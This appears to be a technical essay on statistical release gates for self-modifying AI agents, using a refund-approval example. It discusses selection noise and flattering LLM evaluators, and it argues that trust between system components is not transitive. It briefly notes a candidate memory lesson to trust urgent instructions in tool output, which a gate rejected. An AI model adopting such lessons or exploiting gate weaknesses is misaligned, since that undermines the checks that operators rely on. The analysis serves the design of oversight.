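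Sengupta builds the sensitivity $s$ into a release gate by widening its margin for error. This is sensible, but the paper leaves the gate's safety as an open conjecture when the agent's own changes shift the cases, and its live coding experiments omit this gate because it takes too long to run. For now, a backtest shows how an update would have done on past cases, but only a limited live trial shows the reaction to the update.

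### The best of a hundred worthless candidates

Fresh, complete and representative cases can still mislead if the learner gets enough attempts. Finance has studied this longest, because investors use backtests to choose trading strategies and a computer can try thousands of them in an afternoon. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, ask how good the best of $N$ strategies will look if none of them has any value. If each result is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is approximately

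$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N\mathrm{e}}\right],$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, $\mathrm{e} \approx 2.718$, and $Z^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. For $N = 100$, this gives $0.423 \times 2.33 + 0.577 \times 2.68 \approx 2.5$. The best of 100 worthless candidates therefore looks about 2.5 standard errors better than nothing, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one result. With ten candidates the figure is 1.57, and with 1,000 it is about 3.3.

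The paired test of 1,000 refund requests had a standard error of about 0.007. With that error, the best of 100 candidates that bring no real improvement would appear to gain about 0.018, close to the 0.02 the shop requires. The apparent gain would be lower for thresholds, because thresholds of 0.72 and 0.73 give the same decision on almost every request and are hardly separate attempts. Rewritten prompts or skills can differ much more from each other, so the formula fits them better.

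Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random, then searched 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss level and direction for a monthly trading rule. The best combination had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation) of 1.27. By an ordinary significance test, the chance that the rule had no real edge was below 1%. But the prices were random, so the rule had no edge, and the test was misleading because it didn't account for the other combinations they had tried.

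A longer record lowers the Sharpe ratio that the best worthless strategy reaches by chance. According to the same paper, keeping that ratio down to $S$ on average after $N$ independent attempts takes less than $2\ln N / S^2$ years of data. Because this bound grows with the logarithm of $N$, a gate can correct for many attempts, but only if they are counted. With five years of data, about 45 independent attempts are enough for the best worthless strategy to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. Bailey and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting (fitting the accidents of one sample) if the researcher doesn't report $N$, which is why the refund gate numbers every attempt.

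An ordinary held-out test doesn't solve this by itself, because it also ignores the number of attempts. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a more direct check. They split the records into blocks, pick the best strategy on half of the blocks, and check its rank on the other half. They repeat this for every way of dividing the blocks in half. If the winner often ranks below the median on the other half, the selection process is mostly choosing noise. A gate that has logged every candidate's results could run the same check.

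Actual trading results fit the theory. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* describes a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and sold, whose Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73% between backtest and live use. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies. According to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, backtest results explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance. The later period was only about eight months, short enough for luck to dominate, so the weak link is probably partly due to noise. Markets also change and competitors copy what works, but it is hard to attribute a 73% fall to those effects alone.

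Agents that change themselves can quickly accumulate updates that only appear to help. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a separate language model repeatedly proposed changes to the instructions small models used to solve school mathematics problems. A greedy gate kept every version that scored higher on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of those changes showed no true gain when checked on 120 separate problems. The weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it started. Several statistical rules that compared the current and proposed versions on the same problems accepted fewer than one change per run.

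The PACE rule treats the test as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and ignores problems that both versions get right or both get wrong. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time only the candidate is right, and halves the stake each time only the incumbent is right. The gate accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often it is checked. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. When ZayxShawn planted one real improvement among the noisy proposals, the rule accepted only that one and needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate.

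The limit of 1 in 20 applies to each candidate, so 100 worthless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average. Wu and colleagues instead limit the error across the whole run. They give attempt $k$ an error allowance of $\alpha/[k(k+1)]$, and these allowances never add up to more than $\alpha$, however many attempts there are. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first attempt gets 0.025 and the tenth about 0.00045. When they simulated runs of 40 proposals without such a limit, adopting every change that looked better on eight paired cases, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that brought no improvement.

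But avoiding false acceptances doesn't always produce a better agent. *TAME* (2026) cites experiments by Hu and Tang in which statistical gates didn't beat the greedy gate on the final score over whole runs. In ZayxShawn's own tests with a real improvement available, the two rules reached the same accuracy with the middle-sized model, and the difference with the largest was within the noise of five runs. A change with no effect doesn't lower an exam score, but in a payment system it still requires a review and a trial and makes later problems harder to trace. The refund shop therefore has more reason to be strict than someone running a benchmark does.

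### Reusing the same held-out cases

Fully investigated refund requests are expensive, so the shop will want to use them more than once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that reuse can make test scores badly misleading. They created 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict labels with better than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to match the label in both sets and combined the best 500. The resulting predictor scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on new data. The held-out score was inflated because the analyst had used that set to choose attributes, so it was no longer an independent test.

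Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out cases. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a candidate's average score. The program computes it on both the training and held-out sets and compares the difference with a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison. If the results are close, it returns the training result, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the held-out set can no longer be used. With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment, and in a second experiment with some real patterns in the data, the analyst still found a good predictor. The proof needs stricter settings than those in the experiment, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they ran.

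A second method in the paper, SparseValidate, is closer to a release gate because it answers only yes or no. It works by counting how much the answers can reveal. Suppose a gate has tested up to 100 candidates on the same cases and stops after two acceptances. There are at most

$$1 + 100 + \binom{100}{2} = 5{,}051$$

possible patterns of answers that the learner could have seen. If a worthless candidate chosen in advance had a one-in-a-million chance of passing, one chosen after seeing the answers has at most 5,051 times that chance, or about 0.5%. This puts a number on the advantage of the accept-or-reject feedback in the sealed audit, since a learner that sees exact scores can receive vastly more patterns. The gate does need a test strict enough for the one-in-a-million figure, and so more cases.

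Both methods prevent the learner from fitting chance patterns in one sample, but requests from last winter still won't include frauds invented since then. For a shop with a steady supply of requests, drawing new ones is simpler and keeps the test up to date.

### Correcting for a flattering evaluator

So far the gate has had the right answer for each case. In practice it will often use a cheaper substitute, such as a language model that reads each request and marks the decision right or wrong. If that model tends to accept customers' claims as true, it will mark too many automatic payments as right and make 0.72 look better than it is. A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error.

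Lonkar deals with it by using two samples. On the first, of size $n$, the everyday evaluator scores the candidate and the comparison version, and the average difference is $\bar d$. On the second, the calibration sample of size $m$, a more trusted procedure (here, full investigation by staff) scores both versions as well. Let $\bar w$ be the average amount by which the everyday evaluator overstates the candidate's gain on that sample. The corrected lower bound is

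$$L = \bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}} - \left(\bar w + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e)}{m}}\right), \qquad e = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}.$$

The first square root is the evaluation allowance, which covers chance error in the first sample, and the second is the calibration allowance. Both come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent values is likely to be from its true mean. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a difference between two versions lies between −1 and 1, and a difference between two such differences lies between −2 and 2. The second range is twice as wide, so the calibration allowance is twice as large for the same number of cases.

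The term $e$ divides the error budget $\alpha$ among all the tests the gate will ever run, where $R$ is the number of measures and $j$ is the attempt number. Because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the evaluation allowances add up to half the budget over infinitely many attempts, and the calibration allowances add up to the other half. If the assumptions hold, the chance that the gate ever accepts a candidate that fails its true requirements is at most $\alpha$.

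With a budget of 0.05, two measures and 5,000 cases in each sample, the first candidate has $e \approx 0.0076$. The evaluation allowance is about 0.044 and the calibration allowance about 0.088. For the tenth candidate they are 0.062 and 0.123. Suppose the shop tests only requests between 0.72 and 0.80, where the effect is large, and the language model reports a gain of 0.30, of which calibration shows 0.10 to be flattery. For a first candidate the bound is

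$$0.30 - 0.044 - (0.10 + 0.088) = 0.068,$$

which passes a required gain of 0.05. With identical results, a tenth candidate gets only 0.015 and fails.

Lonkar also works out how many cases are enough for a good candidate to pass. To detect a true gain $g$ above the threshold, with that margin split equally between the two sources of error, it is sufficient that

$$n \ge \frac{32\ln(1/e)}{g^2} \quad \text{and} \quad m \ge \frac{128\ln(1/e)}{g^2}.$$

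When $g = 0.1$, testing the first candidate requires about 15,600 evaluation cases and 62,500 calibration cases per measure. Testing the tenth requires about 30,400 and 121,400.

The shop uses the cheap evaluator to avoid the expense of the trusted procedure, but every calibration case needs that procedure. If staff investigated the test cases directly, there would be no calibration term, and by the same inequality about 3,900 cases would be enough for the same gain. A shop able to investigate 62,500 requests should therefore investigate the test cases directly. Calibration is worthwhile only if the bound makes use of how rarely the two evaluators disagree, or if one calibration sample serves many candidates. Lonkar mentions tighter bounds as an option, and warns that sharing a calibration sample would need its own justification, because an update can change the agent's style in ways that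 affect the evaluator.

The bound is also too loose for strict margins. At 5,000 cases, the two allowances for a first candidate total more than 0.13, so a candidate with no observed loss and no evaluator bias would still fail the shop's margin of 0.01 on the protected measure. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two versions differ completely on every request. In the shop's earlier test, they differed on 54 of 1,000 requests. At that rate, a normal approximation would give an evaluation allowance of about 0.008 instead of 0.044.

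Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation with synthetic scores and no actual agent. Each campaign consisted of ten candidates, and each candidate had an even chance of being beneficial (a true gain of 0.25) or harmful (a true loss of 0.10). The required gain was 0.05 and the margin on the protected measure 0.20. The uncorrected rule used the same evaluation allowance but left out calibration. With 5,000 cases in each sample and 3,000 campaigns per row, the results were:

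| Evaluator bias | Campaigns with a harmful acceptance, uncorrected | Campaigns with a harmful acceptance, corrected | Beneficial candidates accepted, uncorrected | Beneficial candidates accepted, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 100% | 65.7% |

The contrast in the last row follows almost directly from the chosen numbers. A harmful candidate with a true effect of −0.10 and a bias of 0.25 appears to gain 0.15, which is well above 0.05 after the evaluation allowance. With a bias of 0.10, it appears to gain nothing and fails. The three exceptions are about what chance would produce, since one campaign in 1,024 contains no harmful candidate to accept. The simulation shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but it does not measure how often real evaluators overestimate a candidate by this much.

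With the correction, the rule also rejected between a quarter and a half of the beneficial candidates at this sample size. By the tenth attempt, the two allowances total 0.185, which reduces a true gain of 0.25 to 0.065, only 0.015 above the required 0.05. It is unclear why the rule accepted the most candidates at a bias of 0.10, since the correction should remove a steady bias whatever its size. With 20,000 cases in each sample, the rule accepted every beneficial candidate and still accepted no harmful ones.

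In a further run that deliberately broke one assumption, the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25 on the test cases but by only 0.05 on the calibration cases. With 100,000 cases in each sample, the corrected rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The refund shop could easily make this mistake by calibrating the language model on lost parcels, where the courier's records limit its errors, and then using it to judge claims about broken goods.

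## Choose how strict the release gate should be

A release gate can let a harmful update through (a false acceptance) or block a useful one (a false rejection). Lonkar's corrected rule avoided false acceptances in the main simulation but often made false rejections. For a given number of test cases, a stricter rule usually leads to fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

How strict the gate should be depends on how good the proposals are. Suppose a learner makes 100 proposals, each good one is worth +2 and each harmful one −1, and the effects add up. The gate passes 90% of the good proposals and 20% of the harmful ones. If 30 are good, accepting everything yields 60 − 70 = −10, while the gate passes 27 good and 14 harmful ones, which yields 54 − 14 = +40. If 90 are good, accepting everything yields +170 and the gate only +160, because it avoids a loss of 8 by blocking eight harmful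 updates but loses 18 by blocking nine good ones.

| Good candidates out of 100 | Accept everything | Use the gate | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −85 | −10 | 0 |
| 30 | −10 | +40 | 0 |
| 80 | +140 | +140 | 0 |
| 90 | +170 | +160 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the share of good candidates, $g$ the gain from a good one and $h$ the harm from a bad one. If the gate passes a share $a$ of the good candidates and $b$ of the harmful ones, it does better than accepting everything when

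$$(1-p)(1-b)\,h > p\,(1-a)\,g.$$

The left side is the harm the gate prevents, and the right side is the gain it gives up. With the numbers above, the gate is the best choice when between 10% and 80% of candidates are good. Below 10%, even the candidates that pass do more harm than good in total.

### A gate that stopped the learning

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, tested both ends of this range in a very simple simulation where a robot pushes objects to a target with a single action. The robot starts with two tasks and then gets eight more, one at a time, each with an object that slides differently. After each new task, the learner proposes an update. The update must raise success on the new task by at least 5 percentage points and lower it by no more than 5 points on any earlier task. They ran this with 32 random seeds, for 256 attempted updates.

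One gate used the same worst-case confidence bound that made Lonkar's rule demanding. With three comparisons, it needs 4,229 paired cases per comparison to confirm that an old skill is intact, even if the two versions never differ. A second gate counted only the cases where the two versions had different results, and needs 117. In a test of both gates on the same 256 updates, with 2,000 test episodes each, the first admitted none and the second admitted 81 (31.6%). With 20,000 episodes, the first still admitted none and the second admitted 229.

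Ma and Wu then let each rule's decisions shape what the robot learned next, again with 2,000 episodes per update:

| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success | Success lost on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Worst-case gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Always adopt, trained on old and new tasks | 100% | 100.0% | 0 |
| Always adopt, trained on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 |

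Adopting every update was either the best or the worst policy, depending on how the learner made its updates. When training included stored examples from earlier tasks, no update damaged an old skill, so a gate could only slow the robot down. When training used the new task alone, 251 of the 256 updates damaged old skills. The simulation is deliberately easy, and the comparison isn't perfectly matched because the gated runs chose among four kinds of candidate. The results still show that a gate can have a perfect safety record just because it rejects every update.

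Ma and Wu therefore propose counting missed opportunities, which are rounds where at least one candidate met the requirements but the gate didn't adopt any that met them. They count rounds instead of candidates because a gate that adopts one of four qualifying candidates hasn't made three mistakes. The paired gate missed 60.4% of its opportunities.

### Accepting every revision

*Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan et al., 2026) found the opposite with a more realistic agent. A coding agent controls a simulated robot arm through screenshots and a few tools. In each round, a second agent reads records of past attempts and proposes one change to the first agent's harness. A champion-challenger rule adopts the change only if the new version completes more of a fixed set of tasks than the current one.

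With 100 cases per round, this rule promoted eight of 30 revisions, and success on tasks outside the training set rose from 51% to 67%. In a separate run that accepted every revision, success on the training cases rose from 42% to 47% in five rounds, then fell to 34% by round eight and was 38% in round ten. Each bad revision became the basis for the next one, so the losses didn't simply add up as in the worked example.

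The champion-challenger rule has no margin for chance, so it isn't strict. A similar greedy gate did badly in ZayxShawn's experiments, where no real improvement was available. The rule probably worked here because some proposals were good and 100 cases were enough to recognise several of them. With five cases per round, the same rule promoted one revision in 30 rounds and ended at 47%, below the starting point. The small test made it easier both to promote a bad revision and to miss a good one, since one lucky result could decide a promotion and most of the other revisions ended in a tie. These are single runs, though, and Wei and colleagues didn't measure the accept-everything runs on the outside tasks.

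*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that proposal quality explains the difference. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter robot model with two methods, one that tended to damage it and one that worked. Their gate kept an update if it did at least as well as its predecessor on 200 fresh test episodes. With the damaging method, the gated model finished six rounds 15.5 points ahead of the ungated one on one set of tasks and 8.4 points ahead on another. With the working method, they also tried a looser gate that tolerated drops of up to 5 points. After twelve rounds it was ahead of the original gate by 0.3 to 1.7 points, which is small enough to be chance. They didn't test the working method without a gate.

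Improving the learner can be an alternative to adjusting the gate. Wang and colleagues kept the strict gate but let a language model revise the damaging training method, and success rose by a further 4.3 and 3.6 points.

### Strict rules on small tests

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, examined systems that rewrite an agent's written skills and test each version on at most 30 tasks. When they replayed the systems' acceptance rules on candidates identical to the original skill, selection alone could produce gains as large as those the systems reported. They recommend accepting a change only if its gain exceeds what selection alone could produce.

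With only 30 tasks, a gate strict enough to block nearly all useless updates also blocks most good ones. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, and the old and new versions run independently on the 30 tasks. A gate that accepts any higher score passes this update about 74% of the time, but it also passes about 45% of updates that change nothing. If the new version must solve at least eight more tasks than the old one, the gate passes only about 3% of the useless updates, but only about 12% of the good ones.

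If these rates apply to the example with 30 good candidates, and harmful updates pass as often as useless ones, the strict rule yields 7.2 − 2.1 = 5.1 and the lenient one 44.4 − 31.5 = 12.9. If each harmful update subtracted 3 instead of 1, the strict rule would yield 0.9 and the lenient one −50.1. The strict rule can therefore be the better choice when harmful updates do enough damage, even though it blocks almost nine out of ten good ones.

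Accepting useless updates can also make an agent less efficient. The 16 skills that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded only 0.1 points more often than the original on average, but made the agent read about 16% more input. However, a stricter gate can reject the best version. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a gate kept the best version from fifteen candidate pools, but from only six when it also had to limit losses relative to the incumbent.

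A well-chosen measure can reduce both errors without more test cases. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model worked on simulated household tasks and edited its own weights between work periods. Many of its replies reached the length limit before naming an action, which wasted the step. In each editing session, the agent could compare the edited model with the previous version on practice tasks. It could then request one confirmation run on 256 reserved tasks that it couldn't otherwise run. Its instructions were to keep an edit only if the rate of the targeted failure clearly fell and the share of completed tasks didn't fall.

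Over four nights, the agent kept one edit. On the first and third nights, it found nothing worth confirming. On the fourth, practice tests suggested that it was completing more tasks, but the reserved tasks showed no gain, so it withdrew the edit as overfitted. The agent made this decision itself, whereas the gate would make it in the two-check design. A smaller, 9-billion-parameter model never requested a test, but the system ran the confirmation anyway and the edit failed.

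A strict gate can easily reject a useful edit. In the surviving edit's confirmation, wasted steps fell clearly, by 6.3 points with a standard error of 1.1. Completed tasks rose by 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.1, just short of the two standard errors that the agent had to treat as the limit of noise, so a rule that required a clear rise in completed tasks would have rejected the edit. On separate tasks with 48 random seeds each, the edited agent completed 45.2%, compared with 41.6% before, and the 95% interval for the gain ran from 1.9 to 5.2 points. The refund gate can use the same approach by requiring a clear gain on a measure that the threshold affects directly, such as same-day decisions, and only ruling out losses on broader measures.

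### Cases chosen to break the lesson

A gate can also separate good updates from bad ones better if it picks cases where a bad update is likely to fail. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, apply this to lessons that an agent wants to store in memory. Each lesson has to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check it. The gate adds the lesson temporarily and runs three groups of cases:

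- Eight cases where the lesson should help, although they differ on the surface from the episode that produced it. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, must rise by at least 0.03.
- Sixteen cases chosen to expose a lesson that applies too widely, such as decoys that look similar but need a different response. The lesson may fail at most 5% of them.
- Sixteen cases that the agent already solved. The average loss may be at most 0.01.

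In one run, the gate committed 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 improved results on the first group of cases by enough, but failed an average of 22.8% of the second group, which was designed to break them. A gate that checked only for gains would have committed all 101. When Tang and colleagues removed the second group, the share of committed lessons that turned out to be harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

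The limits are stricter than they look. A single failure among the 16 cases in the second group is 6.25%, which is enough to reject a lesson. If the cases are independent, a lesson with a long-run failure rate of 3% on such cases has a 61% chance of passing all 16, and one with a rate of 10% still has a 19% chance. The test therefore blocks many acceptable lessons and lets some bad ones through, which is hard to avoid with so few cases.

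Tang and colleagues recover some of the blocked lessons by narrowing them once and retesting them. Under one lesson, the agent was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. This raised the score by 10.4 points but failed three of the 16 cases, because the lesson also applied when the user wanted a second event or only a changed reminder. The narrower version applied only if exactly one event matched and the user asked to change its time. It gained 7.6 points and failed no cases. Another lesson, to trust urgent instructions in a tool's output, failed five cases, and the gate rejected it because no narrower condition cleanly separated its failures. Without the narrowing step, the average gain from committed lessons fell from 12.9 to 10.6 points, and harmful lessons became slightly more common.

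The refund learner could do the same. If 0.72 fails because of claims about broken goods, the learner could propose 0.72 only for lost parcels with a courier's report. That narrower proposal would be a new candidate, so it would need fresh cases.

### Setting the pass mark for refunds

The shop first needs to know what share of the learner's proposals are good, which it can't count directly because it sees only the gate's decisions. But if it knows the gate's error rates and a share $q$ of candidates passes, it can work backwards:

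$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

With the rates in the first example, 41 passes out of 100 imply 30 good candidates, and 83 passes imply 90. To estimate $b$, the shop can submit thresholds it knows are harmful. To estimate $a$, it can retest a random sample of both accepted and rejected candidates on many more cases and see what share of the good ones had passed. A low pass rate alone is little evidence that the gate is too strict, but *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) warns that an overly conservative gate could freeze the agents.

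The share can also change over time. In a kitchen simulation, Wei and colleagues started with a harness that succeeded in two of 100 attempts. The first two revisions raised this to 26 and then 37, and the next two scored lower. When an agent does almost everything wrong, most changes can't make it much worse, but a bad change can do more damage to a refund agent that already works well.

The amount of harm a bad update does can matter more than the share of good proposals. On benchmarks, gains and losses are often similar in size. In *EMAS* (2026), a system that revises teams of agents, successful revisions aimed at accuracy gained 4.46 points on average, and the 39 accepted revisions that lowered accuracy lost 3.03. In a payment system, though, one bad update can cost far more than a good one saves. With 90 good candidates out of 100, the gate in the first example becomes worthwhile once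 the loss from a harmful update exceeds 2.25. If that loss is 10, accepting everything yields +80 and using the gate yields +142.

The harm from a bad update depends on how soon the shop can undo it and what it can recover. Suppose a bad threshold leads to €500 of wrongful refunds a day, and the shop learns this from disputes after 30 days. By then it has lost €15,000. If the guard had used the new threshold on only 5% of requests at first, the loss would have been about €750. A gate can therefore be more lenient when passing it leads only to a small trial than when it leads to full release.

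Test cases also take time or money. Each of Wei and colleagues' attempts could take up to 30 minutes, and 30 rounds with 100 cases required 3,000 attempts for the new versions alone. Luo and colleagues note that tests on physical robots also involve resetting the scene, wear and human supervision. For the shop, suppose one unit in the first example is worth €10,000 and a full investigation costs €5 per request. With 30 good candidates out of 100, the gate yields €400,000. Investigating 1,000 requests for each candidate would cost €500,000, so the shop would do better to leave the threshold unchanged.

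However, the shop only needs to investigate requests between 0.72 and 0.80, because the others can't affect the comparison. If 100 of the 1,000 requests fall inside that range, the shop can count the other 900 as ties, which reduces the total cost to €50,000 without weakening the test.

A strict gate makes sense at first because the learner has no record and the shop can't recover refunds. If retests later show that most rejected candidates were good, the shop could first lower the required gain in same-day decisions. It should keep the limit on wrongful refunds until it has evidence that harmful proposals are rare or that a trial catches them with little loss.

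## Why passing the release gate does not settle the matter for another component

A release gate that makes no mistakes can still release an update that the spending guard should refuse, so passing the gate doesn't settle whether the guard should use 0.72. The shop has good reason to believe the gate's reports, but skipping a second check because the gate accepted the learner's update relies on transitive trust. This is the rule that if A (the guard) trusts B (the gate) and B trusts C (the learner), then A trusts C. Relations such as "taller than" work this way, but trust generally doesn't.

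### A profitable update that the guard should refuse

Suppose 400 of every 10,000 refund requests score between 0.72 and 0.80. Paying them automatically saves €12 of staff time per request. Twelve of the 400 are fraudulent and cost €300 each, and staff would have caught all twelve.

| Per 10,000 requests | Gate's calculation | Guard's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved on 400 requests | +€4,800 | not included |
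| Refunds paid on 12 frauds | −€3,600 | −€3,600 |
| Result | +€1,200 | −€3,600 |
| Rule | must be above zero | extra fraud losses of at most €2,000 |
| Decision | release | refuse |

The update also stays well within the margin from the earlier backtest. It raises wrongful refunds by 0.12 percentage points, and the gate allows a rise of a full point. A full point would be 100 extra frauds, or €30,000 at €300 each, whereas the guard has room for only six.

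Both decisions are correct given the same figures. A larger backtest wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the gate and the guard apply different criteria. If anything, the guard's decision is less likely to be reversed by chance. If the true average is twelve frauds per 10,000 requests and they occur independently, about 95% of batches of that size would exceed the guard's limit, and about 10% would show a net loss instead of the gate's net gain.

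The guard's limit has just cost the shop €1,200, so it is a mistake if the owner cares only about the total. But the limit may have a purpose that the total doesn't reflect. Staff time saved in the returns department doesn't put cash back into the refund budget, and the saving may be smaller than expected. If the limit is too low, the owner should raise it. If the gate's approval automatically overrode the guard, the limit would have no effect, even though nobody had decided to remove it.

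### Trust and reliance

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to any account of trust that allows this kind of side effect, where B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent and sometimes without A's knowledge. They were writing about public-key cryptography, which lets people check a signature without sharing a secret with the signer. One of its main attractions is that each party can limit whom it has to trust, and transitive trust would undo that.

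Christianson (2013) gives a fuller argument in *Living in an Impossible World*, starting with why anybody needs trust. Alice can't inspect the remote parts of a system, so she takes Bob's word for what is happening there. Trust is a substitute for knowledge, and it always carries a risk. In an example Christianson borrows from Helen Nissenbaum, someone in a room with a psychopath shackled to the wall may feel safe, but not because they trust the psychopath. On this view, the less trust a system requires, the better. If Bob can extend Alice's trust to Carol without telling Alice, then Alice carries a risk she didn't choose and can't estimate.

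The risk can also spread far. Christianson describes a hierarchy of authorities that vouch for people's public keys. To learn one stranger's key, a client may have to follow a chain up one branch and down another. The chain works only if the authorities trust each other, and if that trust is also transitive, the client has to trust every authority in the tree.

In his simplest example, Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob has had excellent service, so he honestly recommends Carol. But Carol treated him well because she is attracted to him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was right to trust Carol, and Alice was right to think him honest, but his experience was a poor guide to how Carol would treat anyone else. A gate can be in Bob's position once it has accepted or rejected many of a learner's proposals, because the learner's later proposals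 may suit the gate's cases better than anyone else's.

Trust is easily confused with reliance, but only reliance is transitive. If Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. Reliance doesn't require trust, however, because Alice may be able to check the result. In Christianson's example, only Bob can issue a security certificate for Alice's software, and he relies on Carol to run the tests. The tests are public, so Alice can run them herself to check whether Bob acted correctly. She still relies on Bob for the certificate, but she doesn't have to trust his claim that the software passed.

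The spending guard is in the same position. Even with a second check, it still relies on the learner to propose new thresholds and on the gate to remove bad ones, but the check reduces the risk of acting on their results.

The guard's builder can think highly of the gate and still want a second check, because they would rather not bear the consequences of the gate's errors. Christianson distinguishes trusting someone from believing them trustworthy. Alice may believe Bob is trustworthy but have no need to trust him, or she may trust him without believing he is trustworthy because an insurer will cover the loss.

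### Where the proof of transitivity breaks

Christianson sets out an argument that trust must be transitive in order to find the mistake in it. He defines trust as a rule of inference. A trusts B about X if, whenever A believes that B says X, A believes X. For a program, "believes X" can mean "has authority to act as if X were true", so the definition doesn't require software to hold opinions.

He then makes the argument as strong as possible by splitting A's trust in B into two parts:

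- Competence: if A believes that B believes X, then A believes X.
- Honesty: if A believes that B says X, then A believes that B believes X.

Together these imply trust as defined above. Now suppose that A trusts B in both respects, that A knows B trusts C about X, and that A hears C say X. The argument goes as follows:

1. If B knew what A knows, B would believe that C says X.
2. B trusts C about X, so B would then believe X.
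3. A trusts B's competence, so A can believe whatever B would believe if B knew the facts.
4. Therefore A believes X merely because C said it, which means that A trusts C about X.

The argument would work just as well if B were a liar, which is the first sign that something is wrong with it. The mistake is in the first step. A knows what C said to A, but can't infer from that what C would have said to B, or how B would have understood it.

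Christianson's counterexample depends on this gap. Carol keeps a back-up copy of the key to Bob's online account. Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Carol. While Bob is offline, Carol faces a shutdown and must either broadcast the key, so that Bob doesn't lose access, or destroy it, so that nobody else gets it. Bob's security policy determines which, and Alice doesn't know the policy. Carol gives Alice a message for Bob that contains what looks like his key. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. If Alice takes Carol at her word, she now believes that a false key is Bob's.

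Nobody broke any trust that existed. Carol followed Bob's policy, so Bob was right to trust her, and he didn't deceive Alice because he told her nothing. Alice went wrong only if she assumed that Bob's trust in Carol gave her a reason to believe what Carol told her. One repair Christianson suggests is to define Alice's trust in Bob in terms of what Bob says to her in particular. Alice may still choose to treat some of Bob's statements to other people as if he had made them to her, but she then makes that assumption openly.

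The same thing can happen in the refund agent without a coded message. The gate's log records that 0.72 passed, which means that the backtest found a net gain and few enough wrongful refunds. That entry is true, but a guard would misread it by taking "passed" to mean that extra fraud losses are within the limit, which the gate never tested.

Trust depends on the truster's beliefs as well as on the facts. Alice may trust a person under one name and distrust the same person under another, without realising that both names refer to one person. In software, components probably make the opposite mistake more often, treating two different things as the same. The guard may have a good reason to accept the version that the gate tested, but that reason no longer applies if somebody has changed the file since. The guard must at least confirm that the update it received is the one in the gate's report.

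Christianson concludes that the users of a shared system don't have to agree on why it is safe, as long as each has good reasons of its own to think so. The gate can accept an update because it saves money, and the guard can accept the same update because it adds little fraud.

### What else changes between components

The gate and the guard in the refund calculation have different purposes and include different costs. Everyday trust is just as specific, depending on both the amount at stake and the kind of task. Christianson quotes a list by the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust one friend to repay $10 but not $10,000, and another to repay $10,000 but not to look after a baby.

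The data can differ even when the purpose and costs are the same. Suppose the guard also protects payments for a new branch abroad, where 8% of the requests between 0.72 and 0.80 are fraudulent instead of 3%. The gate drew its cases from the home market, and its result is accurate there. For 400 such requests abroad, fraud would cost €9,600 and the staff time saved would still be worth only €4,800, so even the gate's own rule would reject the update.

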